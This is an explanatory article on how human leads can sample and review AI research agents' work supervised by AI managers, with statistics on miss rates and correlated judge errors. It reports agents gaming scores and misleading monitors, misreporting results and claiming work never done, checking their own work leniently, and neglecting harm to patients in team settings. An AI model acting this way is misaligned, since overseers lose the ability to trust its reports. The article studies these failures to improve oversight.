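# Skip-level review and random sampling of AI research agents' work by human leads

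## AI managers, worker agents and the human lead's review

Skip-level review is a way of checking research that AI agents carry out under the supervision of other AI agents. The person responsible for the research examines the code, data and records of some experiments directly, rather than relying only on the supervising agent's summaries. One person can examine only a small fraction of the experiments, so reviewers need rules for choosing which ones to examine and for judging the rest from that sample.

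An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools such as a code editor, a web browser and a cluster of processors. It can pursue one task for hours with little supervision. A layered research team has two levels of agents. *Worker agents* carry out research tasks, such as running an experiment or writing up a result. An *AI manager*, also an agent, assigns the tasks, reviews the workers' output, and approves or rejects it. The *human lead* is one level above the AI managers and is responsible for the research.

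The unit of work in such a team is the *output*, normally one finished experiment with its code, data, logs and write-up. Most of an output never reaches the lead. The worker agent condenses its logs into a write-up. The AI manager reads the write-up and perhaps some of the code, then issues a verdict with a line or two of explanation. The lead gets a digest of these verdicts. If the AI manager overlooks an error, the digest looks the same as it would if the error did not exist.

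A *defect* here is an error serious enough to change what someone should conclude from an output. Test questions that leaked into the training data usually count as a defect, but a mislabelled axis rarely does. An *escaped defect* is a defect in an output that the AI manager approved. A reviewer's *miss rate* is the share of defective outputs that the reviewer passes as sound, and the *catch rate* is one minus the miss rate. Both rates apply to people as well as AI managers, since a human lead can review a defective experiment and miss the defect.

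### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

In August 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an unusually detailed account of such a team. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents retrain small language models to remove unwanted behaviour, such as deception, flattery or compliance with disguised harmful requests. They studied ten such problems, all with public benchmarks, so software could score every attempt.

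For each problem, four "librarian" agents first compiled a survey of earlier methods. Five research agents, all running on the model Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the survey and the current leaderboard, searched the web, ranked a few candidate ideas and wrote up its first choice as a short paper. It wrote the paper before any training so that it could not adjust its reasoning to fit the results. A monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, read the code and blocked any method that used benchmark data or took its training data from a stronger model. A second monitor compared the code with the paper and rejected the method if the two differed materially or if the paper left out something needed to repeat the run. Only approved code could train the target model, for about half an hour on one GPU. A separate evaluator scored the outcome, and the score went onto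 the leaderboard for the other agents to build on.

Nobody assigned work in this team. The agents chose their own methods, so the set-up includes the part of an AI manager's job that involves approving work but not directing it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes a case from the same month that comes closer to the full role. An unreleased Claude model working on the Riemann hypothesis generated more than 600 initial ideas and coordinated about sixty subagents to pursue them.

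The Anthropic study is useful here because its agents proposed so many methods, between 44 and 221 for each problem. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 trajectories, the records of agents at work, and excluded the 2.4% in which they detected cheating. They required the short papers because the agents produced far more methods than a person could inspect by rerunning them. Cost helps explain the imbalance. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour in model usage, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. An hour of a person's time therefore cost as much as about 37 hours of an agent's, excluding GPU costs.

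With that many methods, people naturally look hardest at the top of the leaderboard. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the winner's score is biased upwards because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. They ran the chosen methods through a separate behavioural audit that had played no part in choosing them. A lead who skips that step and reads only the winners sees the outputs whose scores are most likely to be inflated by luck, and learns little about the rest.

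### The shortage of human review

The large laboratories have begun to publish figures on how much of their research is done by agents. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI research and development is done by AI, and how well the company oversees its agents. The Chinese technology site IT之家 relayed the results in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), reporting that Claude "led" about 26% of this work at Anthropic in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate rests on about 15,000 tasks from internal records. A Claude model graded how automated each kind of task was, so any bias in how it judges its own contribution directly affects the estimate.

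On the scale Anthropic used, which the research group Epoch AI devised, AI "leads" when it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the outputs. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that a person can do all of that without understanding the work. By definition, a person approved the work counted in the 26%, but the figure doesn't measure how closely they checked it.

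OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives no comparable share but does measure the volume of agent work. In mid-August, the company's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents' total had been smaller than the humans'. If every researcher did nothing but watch agents in real time, they could follow about a third of the agents' work. Over six months, people still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. But a researcher can redirect a stalled run without reviewing its conclusions.

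Code review is under the same pressure. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged as of May 2026, and a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks the second number almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, but the quantity still matters for review because a person or an AI has to read all of it. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes human code review as already the bottleneck inside the company.

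Anthropic's after-the-fact safety monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week for further checks, IT之家 reports. Only the 50 or so with the highest priority go to a person, which is about one in 2,000. These monitors look for dangerous behaviour, not bad science, so the ratio doesn't directly show how many experiments people read.

Academic researchers with no special access have run into the same limit. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of off-the-shelf agents a scope and told them to make progress, but supplied no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, draft papers and proofs that the researchers estimate would take them months to review. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, in which 46% of those who saved time with AI spent more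 than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

All of these are snapshots. The best evidence of change over time comes from open-source software, where anyone can see who reviewed what. Bodkin and colleagues collected proposed code changes from 2,135 public repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents left detectable traces, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. They counted a merged change as reviewed if a person other than its author had formally reviewed it within eight weeks.

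The review rate for changes with no detected AI use stayed near 80% throughout. The rate for changes with detected AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but that gap disappears when repositories are weighted by their number of contributors instead of their number of changes, so a few very busy repositories may account for it. The steep drop was among 42 accounts that use automation to submit changes in bulk (300 or more merged in at least one quarter). People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and fewer than 30% by the spring of 2026.

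Bodkin and colleagues defined the bulk accounts by volume alone and did not establish whether AI wrote the accounts' changes. When they held the set of repositories constant, the rate fell only to about 40%. These results are therefore decent evidence that review declines when one account produces a very large volume of work, but weaker evidence about AI specifically. Bulk accounts' share of merged changes grew from under 5% in early 2024 to about 15% in the second quarter of 2026.

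By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines of reviewed code had fallen to 46% of their early-2024 level for changes without detected AI use, and to 36% for changes with it. Meanwhile, regular contributors submitted nearly three times as much code as before. Multiplying the relative changes in comment rate and code volume gives slightly more than one, so reviewers may be writing as many comments as before but spreading them over far more code. This estimate is rough because the two measurements cover different groups. Some of the decline may also be harmless, because the line counts include machine-generated files that nobody needs to read closely.

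### Where the practice comes from

Skip-level meetings and sampling inspection both predate AI. The skip-level meeting is a custom of large companies with no clear inventor. A senior manager talks with the people two levels down, without the manager in between, to hear what the usual chain of reports filters out. Sampling inspection comes from factories, where testing every part was expensive and some tests destroyed the part. In the 1920s, Harold Dodge and Harry Romig at Bell Telephone Laboratories worked out how many items from a batch an inspector should test, and how many defective ones to tolerate before rejecting the whole batch. The United States Army adopted such plans for munitions during the Second World War, and industrial standards followed. A research lead has no test as quick and dependable as a factory gauge, which gives a reading in seconds. An experiment takes hours to examine,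 and two competent people may disagree about it.

### Random samples, targeted samples and deep review

In a *random sample*, the lead draws outputs by chance, with known probabilities, regardless of how the AI manager rates them. In a *targeted sample*, the lead picks outputs that seem risky or important, such as a surprisingly good result or one on which an expensive training run depends. A *deep review* is a full examination of an output, down to the code, data and raw logs. Outputs from either kind of sample may get a deep review or a five-minute skim.

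If a lead reviews work to find and fix defects, targeting work with warning signs is the better use of the hours, provided that those signs do go along with defects. Measuring how many defects the AI manager misses requires a random sample. Anthropic's 50 transcripts a week, for example, are the most worrying of 100,000, so they are a sensible place to look for trouble but can't be used to estimate how much trouble the other 99,950 contain.

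Review can also influence behaviour. People who expect to answer for a decision tend to check it more carefully, and Bodkin and colleagues rely on this effect in their proposal to have auditors question the people responsible for a piece of AI research. AI managers and worker agents may or may not respond similarly to the prospect of a check. For review to influence behaviour, the sample has to be hard to predict, and every output needs some chance of selection. Bodkin and colleagues would let auditors choose most audits at their discretion, but want a portion drawn at random so that trends can be interpreted, and want the two kinds reported separately.

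### The example week

In a hypothetical week, a layered team produces 1,000 outputs, of which 120 are defective. The AI manager rejects 100 of the outputs and approves the other 900.

| | Defective | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved by the AI manager | 36 | 864 | 900 |
| Rejected by the AI manager | 84 | 16 | 100 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

This AI manager is fairly good. It catches 84 of the 120 defective outputs, a catch rate of 70% and a miss rate of 30%, and it wrongly rejects only 16 of the 880 sound ones. Of the 900 outputs it approves, 36 are defective, so 4% of the work the lead is about to rely on is defective. This 4% is easy to confuse with the miss rate, which measures only how well the AI manager handles defective work. The 4% would rise if the worker agents made more mistakes, even if the AI manager had not changed.

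The human lead knows only the totals in the right-hand column, 900 approved and 100 rejected. The lead wants to learn how those totals divide into defective and sound outputs, and has 60 hours to do it, enough for 30 deep reviews at two hours each. Reviewing all 900 approved outputs would take 1,800 hours, or 30 weeks at 60 hours a week.

If the lead draws all 30 at random from the approved outputs, the sample will include 1.2 defective ones on average, which is few for 60 hours of work if the purpose is to find defects. If the lead instead picks the 30 most suspicious outputs and finds 6 defects, that is five times as many, and those six bad results stay out of the team's later work. But a lead who applies that 20% defect rate to all 900 approved outputs will estimate 180 escaped defects when there are 36.

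## Defects that AI managers miss

The AI manager in the example week approves 36 of the 120 defective outputs. Research on automated review suggests that such misses follow a pattern, so a second AI manager reading the same work may not catch most of them, as it would if they were random. Which defects get through depends on what the manager reads, how far it shares the worker agents' blind spots, whether any agent is responsible for the whole result, and what kind of work tends to win approval.

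### Write-ups that do not match the work

The quickest way for an AI manager to review an output is to read the write-up. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such write-ups describe the work behind them. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to United States national laboratories, provided unpublished ideas for extending their own papers, which became 15 problems in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. Nine agents attempted all 15. For each problem, the agent received the original paper with its code and data, and submitted a new paper with its own code and execution logs. An automated judge running on GPT-6 Astra checked each new paper against the agent's code and logs, using a checklist that the scientists had edited.

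Of the 135 papers, 114 failed the integrity part of the checklist. The judge found a mismatch between paper and code in 90 papers, numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence in 85, and claims of work the agent never did in 68. Many papers had more than one fault. Only two papers presented hard-coded results as computed.

These counts don't translate into a defect rate, because a single failed item was enough to fail a paper, and some failures wouldn't invalidate the paper's conclusion. Even when Lee and colleagues required only 90% of the items, six of the nine agents failed on every paper. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, passed outright on 11 of its 15 papers, although the same model also judged them.

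No AI manager supervised these agents, but each could reopen and re-check its own work in up to five rounds. Lee and colleagues read the work records behind 64 of the papers and saw lenient self-checking in 58. In one, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical function at two settings, then wrote a launch script that covered only one of the settings. It based its completeness check on the script's list instead of the plan, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete even though four planned experiments had never started. A manager that reads "41/41" has no reason to look further, and only comparing the plan with the script would expose the gap.

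In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) investigated where the unsupported numbers in the same papers came from, labelling 256 numerical claims from 18 papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. For instance, a paper might report 71.3% accuracy for the final method when that figure in the log belongs to an earlier version.

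Searching the agent's files for each reported number misses most errors of this kind. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried it, the search accepted between 87% and 95% of the misattributed numbers. They wrote a stricter program that certifies a number only if the text around it points to the right source. A language model given the same evidence accepted about three times as many misattributed numbers as the program did. However, the program certified only about a quarter of the claims, and most of the rest were traceable when people looked. An AI manager using the program would still have to check most claims another way.

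Alfaqeeh and colleagues also had a judge from a different vendor regrade 30 of the papers. The second judge ranked the vendors' agents in the same order as the original judge but passed twice as many papers. A high approval rate can therefore come from a lenient AI manager rather than from sound work.

Some of this can be improved with little extra computing. Grading all 135 papers took about 63 hours of computing time, against 1,943 hours to produce them, so a manager that reads the logs adds only about 3% to the total. It also helps if the numbers come from something other than the worker. Chen and colleagues used a separate evaluator in their study, so the worker agents could not attach a headline score to the wrong method.

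### Blind spots that managers and workers share

An AI manager can have the full record and still fail to recognise an error in it. If the manager runs on the same model as the worker, it may miss the error for the same reason the worker did. Chen and colleagues used the same model for the manager, the research agents and the reviewer that confirmed suspected cheating.

Good measurements of shared error come from panels of model judges, which vote on the right answer to a question. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it, or did neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.39, on a scale where 0 means that one judge's errors give no information about the other's and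 1 means that both fail on exactly the same items.

A standard formula from survey statistics converts this correlation into the number of independent judges that would carry the same information. For *k* judges with an average correlation of ρ:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are worth about 2.2 independent votes (9 / 4.12). Adding judges hardly helps, because the total can't exceed 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6 votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 91% of the time, compared with 99.99% for nine independent judges of the same ability.

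Choosing more capable judges does not solve the problem and may worsen it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reported that accurate models share more of their errors, as do models from the same developer. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, repeated the exercise with newer models, asking them to pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

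Those three models come from three companies, so getting a second opinion from another vendor's model may not add much independence. On the same questions, Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's own models. The correlation between leading models and small open ones was only 0.07, but the small models were wrong far more often, and a panel that mixed the two groups was slightly less accurate than the three leading models alone. Even using a different type of system may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of automated judge, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The study could not establish why.

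All these panels answered short questions. An AI manager reviewing an experiment can run the code to test a suspicion, and the result doesn't depend on the model's opinion, so the correlation could be lower for research review. It could also be higher than in these panels when the manager and worker are the same model.

### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose that the lead in the example week adds a second AI manager, which also misses 30% of defective outputs, and that an objection from either manager is enough to reject an output. If two reviewers have the same miss rate *m* and their misses correlate at ρ, the share of defective outputs that both miss is:

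m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

If two AI managers each miss 30% of defects independently, the chance that both miss a given defect is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. A correlation of 0.6 between their misses, close to the figure that Hossain and colleagues found for the three leading models, adds 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 12.6 percentage points, which raises the chance to 21.6%.

| Correlation between misses | Both managers miss | Escaped defects, out of 120 | Chance that the second manager misses what the first missed |
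|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0% | 11 | 30% |
| 0.2 | 13.2% | 16 | 44% |
| 0.4 | 17.4% | 21 | 58% |
| 0.6 | 21.6% | 26 | 72% |
| 1 | 30.0% | 36 | 100% |

With one manager, 36 defects escape. Adding an independent second manager would reduce that to about 11, but adding one that shares the first manager's blind spots to a degree of 0.6 would reduce it only to about 26, for the same amount of extra review.

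The same reasoning applies to a team with a single AI manager, because the worker agent normally reviews its own work before handing it in. The defects that reach the manager are therefore mostly ones the worker failed to notice. A manager with the same blind spots will catch a smaller share of these than of errors planted at random.

The lead cannot tell from the digest how much the managers' errors overlap, so two approvals look like confirmation either way. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring the overlap on a small set of examples for which someone already knows the right answer. In research, such examples take a lot of work to produce because a person has to examine each experiment closely enough to be sure of the answer.

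### Defects that fall between agents

Some defects appear only when different agents' work is combined. For example, one agent may prepare a dataset and another may write the evaluation, each following its instructions correctly, but together their work lets test questions leak into training. An AI manager that approves the two pieces separately may never see the problem.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied a team organised along these lines. The task was to write software that uses hospital records to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The data made it impossible to meet both goals, so the agents had to choose how to balance them. In one version, a single agent did everything. In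 the other, a manager divided the job into eight modules and gave one to each of eight coding agents, all running on the same model.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and no more than about 5 with two less capable models. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the social psychology term for people's tendency to leave a problem to others when others are present. They had a model read the transcripts and note whether any agent had run the assembled software on real data, noticed harm to patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than single agents. Across the five models, these behaviours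 statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, but the model reading the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its notes.

The results on review are the most worrying for anyone relying on an AI manager, because no arrangement that Srinivasan and colleagues tried reliably brought the team back to the single agent's standard. In one version, the manager had to approve each module before the coder could call it finished. In others, dedicated reviewers did this, or the coders reviewed one another. The researchers also tried telling the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and make one coder responsible for meeting them, with authority to change anyone's code.

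A second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, gave weaker support. The gaps were 3 to 17 points, and diffusion of responsibility consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models, all of which were Claude models. Both tasks also made the agents trade safety against a business goal, so they measured the agents' priorities as well as their attention to errors. But it's reasonable to expect the same problem in research. A manager can be good at catching errors in separate outputs and still approve a set of them that supports a false conclusion.

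### Work shaped to win approval

Errors may also become harder to spot because of review itself. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, make this case for research on whether AI systems are safe. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that agents could produce a convincing but wrong safety assessment without any intention to deceive. The danger lies in tasks with no clear standard of success, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They give five reasons why errors in such work should be harder to find when agents do it:

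1. Training rewards agents for work that people approve. This removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't.
2. Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't. An agent might put the purpose of a test in a file name that the model under test can read, and a human reviewer might not think to look there.
3. Agents share weights, training data and training methods, so their papers are more likely to be wrong in the same way.
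4. Agents produce so much research that a conclusion may rest on a very large body of evidence, with connections between the pieces that nobody has traced.
5. Some arguments may use concepts that people cannot follow at all.

Bowkis and colleagues focus mainly on human reviewers, but the first reason applies to any reviewer whose approval serves as a reward, including an AI manager. An AI manager might handle the second and fifth better than a person would, if it recognises the mistake or can follow the argument. Because of the third and fourth, the pattern of defects matters as well as the number. The 36 escaped defects in the example week would do limited damage if they were unrelated. But if 30 of them came from one faulty evaluation script, and the lead's main conclusion rested on those 30 results, their agreement would make the conclusion look stronger than it was.

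This is more an argument about where automated research is heading than a measurement of current defects. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many of today's errors are relatively easy to catch. Chen and colleagues chose problems with public benchmarks partly to avoid the difficulty, since a benchmark score doesn't depend on whether a reviewer found the paper persuasive. The argument is strongest where no such benchmark exists.

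Pressure to win approval can also arise within a single project, if a worker keeps revising until the manager agrees. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model usage for each. The original authors graded the results and rejected both. The agents had sent their drafts to AI reviewers through dozens of revisions. Those reviewers raised many of the problems that the human authors later raised, and the agents' own review never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly added caveats and carried on instead of fixing the problems.

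An AI manager that accepts a caveat in place of a repair lets through defects it had already caught. In the example week, every rejection is final. If the workers instead resubmitted all 84 rejected defective outputs with only cosmetic changes, and the manager judged each one afresh with the same 30% miss rate, about 25 more defects would escape. If its second verdict correlated with its first at 0.6, about 10 would. Correlated verdicts therefore reduce the risk from resubmission, although they make a second reviewer less likely to catch what the first missed.

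### The record of automated review

Automated review does catch many defects. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a system that sends several agents to look for bugs in each proposed change and then verifies what they find. The share of changes at Anthropic that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the system was introduced, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect. In one case the system flagged a one-line change that would have stopped users from logging in to a service. The engineer later said they would not have caught it.

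In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic also looked back at bugs that had caused incidents on claude.ai and found that an automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of them. This result is better than it sounds, because these bugs had all got past the engineers and whatever checks were then in place, so they were harder to catch than average. For the same reason, the figure isn't comparable to the 70% catch rate in the example week.

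Anthropic has since given automated review more authority. In March 2026 a person still had to approve each change. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes a later arrangement in which software estimates the risk of a change and decides whether it needs approval from two people, one or none. Between June and September the team more than doubled the number of changes it merged, while the share it later had to reverse fell by more than 40%. In November, *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* (Kobie, 2026) reported on a product that lets other companies' agents approve changes too. Anthropic warns that the product may miss bugs.

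None of these figures measures how many defects the reviewer missed. The share of findings that engineers marked incorrect covers only bugs the reviewer reported, and the incident analysis includes only bugs that caused noticeable trouble. Reversals also depend on someone noticing the defect, which is a fair assumption for software that many people use every day. People are less likely to notice leaked test data in an experiment, because the experiment produces a good score instead of crashing, and the team then builds on the result.

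The cheating figures from Chen and colleagues have the same limitation. They excluded the 39 of 1,601 trajectories (2.4%) that their monitor flagged. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. The others involved attempts to mislead the reviewer or training data that imitated the benchmark, and some fell into more than one category. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a method that the study reported.

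The monitor found 39 cheating trajectories, but it may have missed others. If it caught 70% of them, the true number was about 56. If it caught 30%, the true number was about 130, or 8% of all trajectories. The catch rate cannot be worked out from the count alone. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the same monitor might catch a smaller share of cheating by agents that were. The count also leaves out honest mistakes, which are defects too. There is better evidence for the reported methods, which also improved results on a benchmark that the agents never saw and in a separate behavioural audit, neither of which depended on the monitor.

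Gusev and Bernal Neira had a fresh agent review every result that their groups of agents produced. They found no major errors in the part they checked themselves, which is encouraging, but that part represents the rest only if they chose it without regard to how good it looked. Some of their results have firmer support from a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a mathematical argument by fixed rules. It isn't prone to missing the same errors as a language model, but someone still has to confirm that it proved the statement that matters. Most experiments have no equivalent check.

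### Selection that does not depend on the manager

An AI manager's confidence ratings and its list of doubtful outputs come from the same judgement it used to approve the defective work. A lead who examines the 30 approvals the manager was least sure about may well find several defects, but probably few of the kind the manager cannot recognise. A second AI manager is a better guide to those only to the extent that its errors differ from the first one's.

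A random sample of 30 approved outputs gives each of the 36 escaped defects the same 1 in 30 chance of selection, however confident the manager was and however convincing the write-up. Human reviewers miss defects too, and agents may adapt to checks. Defects that arise where one agent's work depends on another's are still hard to find, because the lead will find one only by tracing an output back to the data and code that other workers supplied.

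The lead's findings can also serve as the trusted examples that Hossain and colleagues recommend. If two AI managers have reviewed the same outputs, the lead can check whether both missed a defect found in the sample or only one did. A week's sample of 30 outputs contains an average of only 1.2 defective ones, so the lead would need many weeks of reviews to estimate the correlation between the two managers' misses.

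## How many outputs to review

A lead might review a random sample of outputs to find out whether any defects are getting past the AI manager, to estimate how many are, or to remove them. These goals require very different numbers of reviews. The arithmetic is simplest if the lead draws approved outputs at random and recognises every defect. In practice, reviewers miss some defects and defects tend to come in groups, both of which increase the number of reviews needed.

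### The chance of finding at least one defect

Suppose that a share *p* of the approved outputs is defective. An output drawn at random is then sound with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent draws are all sound with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one is defective is whatever remains:

chance of finding a defect = 1 − (1 − p)^n

In the example week, *p* is 0.04 and the lead has time for 30 reviews. The chance that none of the 30 is defective is 0.96^30, or about 0.29, so the lead has a 71% chance of finding at least one defective output. In roughly three such weeks out of ten, the lead would spend all 60 hours reviewing and find nothing, although 36 approved outputs were defective.

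To choose the number of reviews, the lead picks the chance of success *C* and solves for *n*:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For a 95% chance, this is ln(0.05) / ln(0.96), or 73.4, which rounds up to 74 reviews. At two hours each they take 148 hours, about two and a half weeks of the lead's time. The answer depends heavily on the defect rate:

| Share of approved outputs that are defective | Chance that 30 reviews find at least one | Reviews needed for a 95% chance |
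|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 299 |
| 2% | 45% | 149 |
| 4% | 71% | 74 |
| 8% | 92% | 36 |
| 20% | 99.9% | 14 |

The lead can use the formula without knowing the defect rate in advance by setting *p* to the lowest rate that would change what they do. For example, if the lead would carry on at a 2% defect rate but stop and investigate at 8%, they can set *p* to 8%. If they then review 36 outputs a week, they are unlikely to find no defects in a week when the rate is 8%.

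Reviewing 30 random outputs removes few defects. It finds an average of 1.2 of the 36, which lowers the defect rate among approved outputs from 4% to 3.9%. Removing half of the defects this way would take 450 reviews, or 15 weeks at 30 a week.

### What a clean sample proves

If the lead reviews 30 outputs and finds no defects, the natural estimate of the defect rate is zero, which is almost certainly too low. A more useful figure is the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample. By convention, that is the rate at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

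(1 − p)^30 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5%

Even if a sample of 30 has no defects, the defect rate could still be as high as about 9.5%, at 95% confidence. Among 900 approved outputs, that would be about 85 defective ones. The 95% means that if the true rate were 9.5% or higher, no more than one sample in 20 would have no defects. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 9.5%, because that also depends on what the lead knew about the AI manager beforehand.

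The rule of three approximates the upper limit as 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3 and, for small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. For 30 reviews, the rule gives 10% instead of 9.5%. A lead who wants to say that fewer than 1% of approved outputs are defective needs about 300 reviews without a defect, which is ten weeks of work.

One defect in the sample raises the limit considerably:

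| Defects found in 30 reviews | Chance of this result in the example week | Simple estimate of the defect rate | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 0% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 37% | 3.3% | 14.9% |
| 2 | 22% | 6.7% | 19.5% |
| 3 | 9% | 10.0% | 23.9% |

The true rate is 4% in every row. A lead who compared two such weeks might see the count rise from zero to two and wrongly conclude that the AI manager had got worse. One week of reviews can rule out a very high rate, but the sample is too small to show whether the rate is changing.

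### Samples of 30 in AutoAnalysis

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used samples of this size to check a real research pipeline. The pipeline's AI agents carry out a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) on whether people and AI perform better together than apart. In the October 2026 run, a screening agent read 15,495 titles and abstracts and kept 2,403 papers. A second agent read those papers in full and kept 420. The pipeline then extracted 1,955 effect sizes (standardised differences in performance between two conditions) from the 420 papers.

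After finalising the pipeline, Vaccaro and colleagues themselves checked 30 papers at each of the three steps. They call this a sanity check rather than a formal reliability study, and they give no error counts. They do give results for an audit agent, which checked its own random sample of 30 papers at each step. The agent ran on a Claude model, while the pipeline ran on GPT models. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-text decisions, and it found no incorrect mean, standard deviation or sample size at the extraction step.

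The audit agent found no extraction errors in a sample of 30 papers, so up to about 9.5% of the 420 papers, or around 40, could still contain one. That limit holds only if the agent would have noticed any error in the sample, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that models from different families may make similar mistakes.

When an agent screens thousands of papers, a small audit sample can miss many errors. The agent excluded 13,092 records at the screening step, about 84% of the total. If the audit sample had the same mix, about 25 of its 30 papers were exclusions. Even if all 25 were correct, as many as 11% of the exclusions could have been wrong. That is nearly 1,500 papers, compared with the 2,403 that the agent kept. Most of them would probably have been excluded later anyway, since only 17% of the kept papers passed the full reading. Still, missing studies can bias a meta-analysis, and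 25 correct exclusions are too few to rule that out. Vaccaro and colleagues call for larger independent audits that would estimate missed papers as well as wrong numbers.

Auditing 30 papers would still very probably have exposed a badly broken step. If a fifth of the extracted papers had contained a wrong number, a reliable auditor would have had a 99.9% chance of finding at least one error.

### Allowing for a reviewer who misses defects

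So far the lead has recognised every defect. With a catch rate of *c*, a review finds a defect only if the output is defective and the lead notices, which happens with probability *c* × *p*. The formula becomes:

chance of finding a defect = 1 − (1 − c × p)^n

If the lead catches 60% of defects, the chance of finding one in each review in the example week is 2.4% instead of 4%. The lead's chance of finding at least one in 30 reviews falls from 71% to about 52%, and the lead needs 124 reviews instead of 74 for a 95% chance. On average, the lead finds 0.7 defects a week.

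A clean sample is also weaker evidence. The 9.5% limit now applies only to defects the lead would have noticed, so the limit on all defects is 9.5% / 0.6, or nearly 16%, which is about 143 of the 900 outputs. The same division corrects an estimate of the defect rate. If a reviewer who catches 60% of defects finds them in 3% of outputs, the best estimate of the true rate is 5%. These corrections require the catch rate, which the lead can only measure by testing reviewers on outputs with known defects.

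False alarms, by contrast, raise the estimate. Thirty random approvals include about 29 sound outputs. If the lead wrongly judged 2% of sound work defective, that would add about 0.6 false defects a week, almost as many as the 0.7 real ones. When defects are rare, a lead could easily double the estimated defect rate unless they confirm each finding, for instance by rerunning the experiment with the fault corrected.

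### The number reviewed matters more than the percentage

Organisations often set review rates as percentages. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), for example, describes teams whose AI judges send low-confidence responses to experts, while people also check a random percentage of the high-confidence ones. A percentage is convenient for planning, but it is a poor guide to how much a sample reveals. The next table compares reviewing 30 outputs per batch with reviewing one output in every 30, for batches in which 4% of outputs are defective.

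| Approved outputs | Chance that 30 reviews find a defect | Reviews at a rate of one in 30 | Chance that they find a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 72% | 10 | 34% |
| 900 | 71% | 30 | 71% |
| 9,000 | 71% | 300 | over 99.9% |
| 90,000 | 71% | 3,000 | over 99.9% |

A lead who reviews 30 outputs learns nearly as much about a batch of 90,000 as about a batch of 300. Reviewing the fixed percentage gives too little assurance about the small batch and takes 6,000 hours for the largest.

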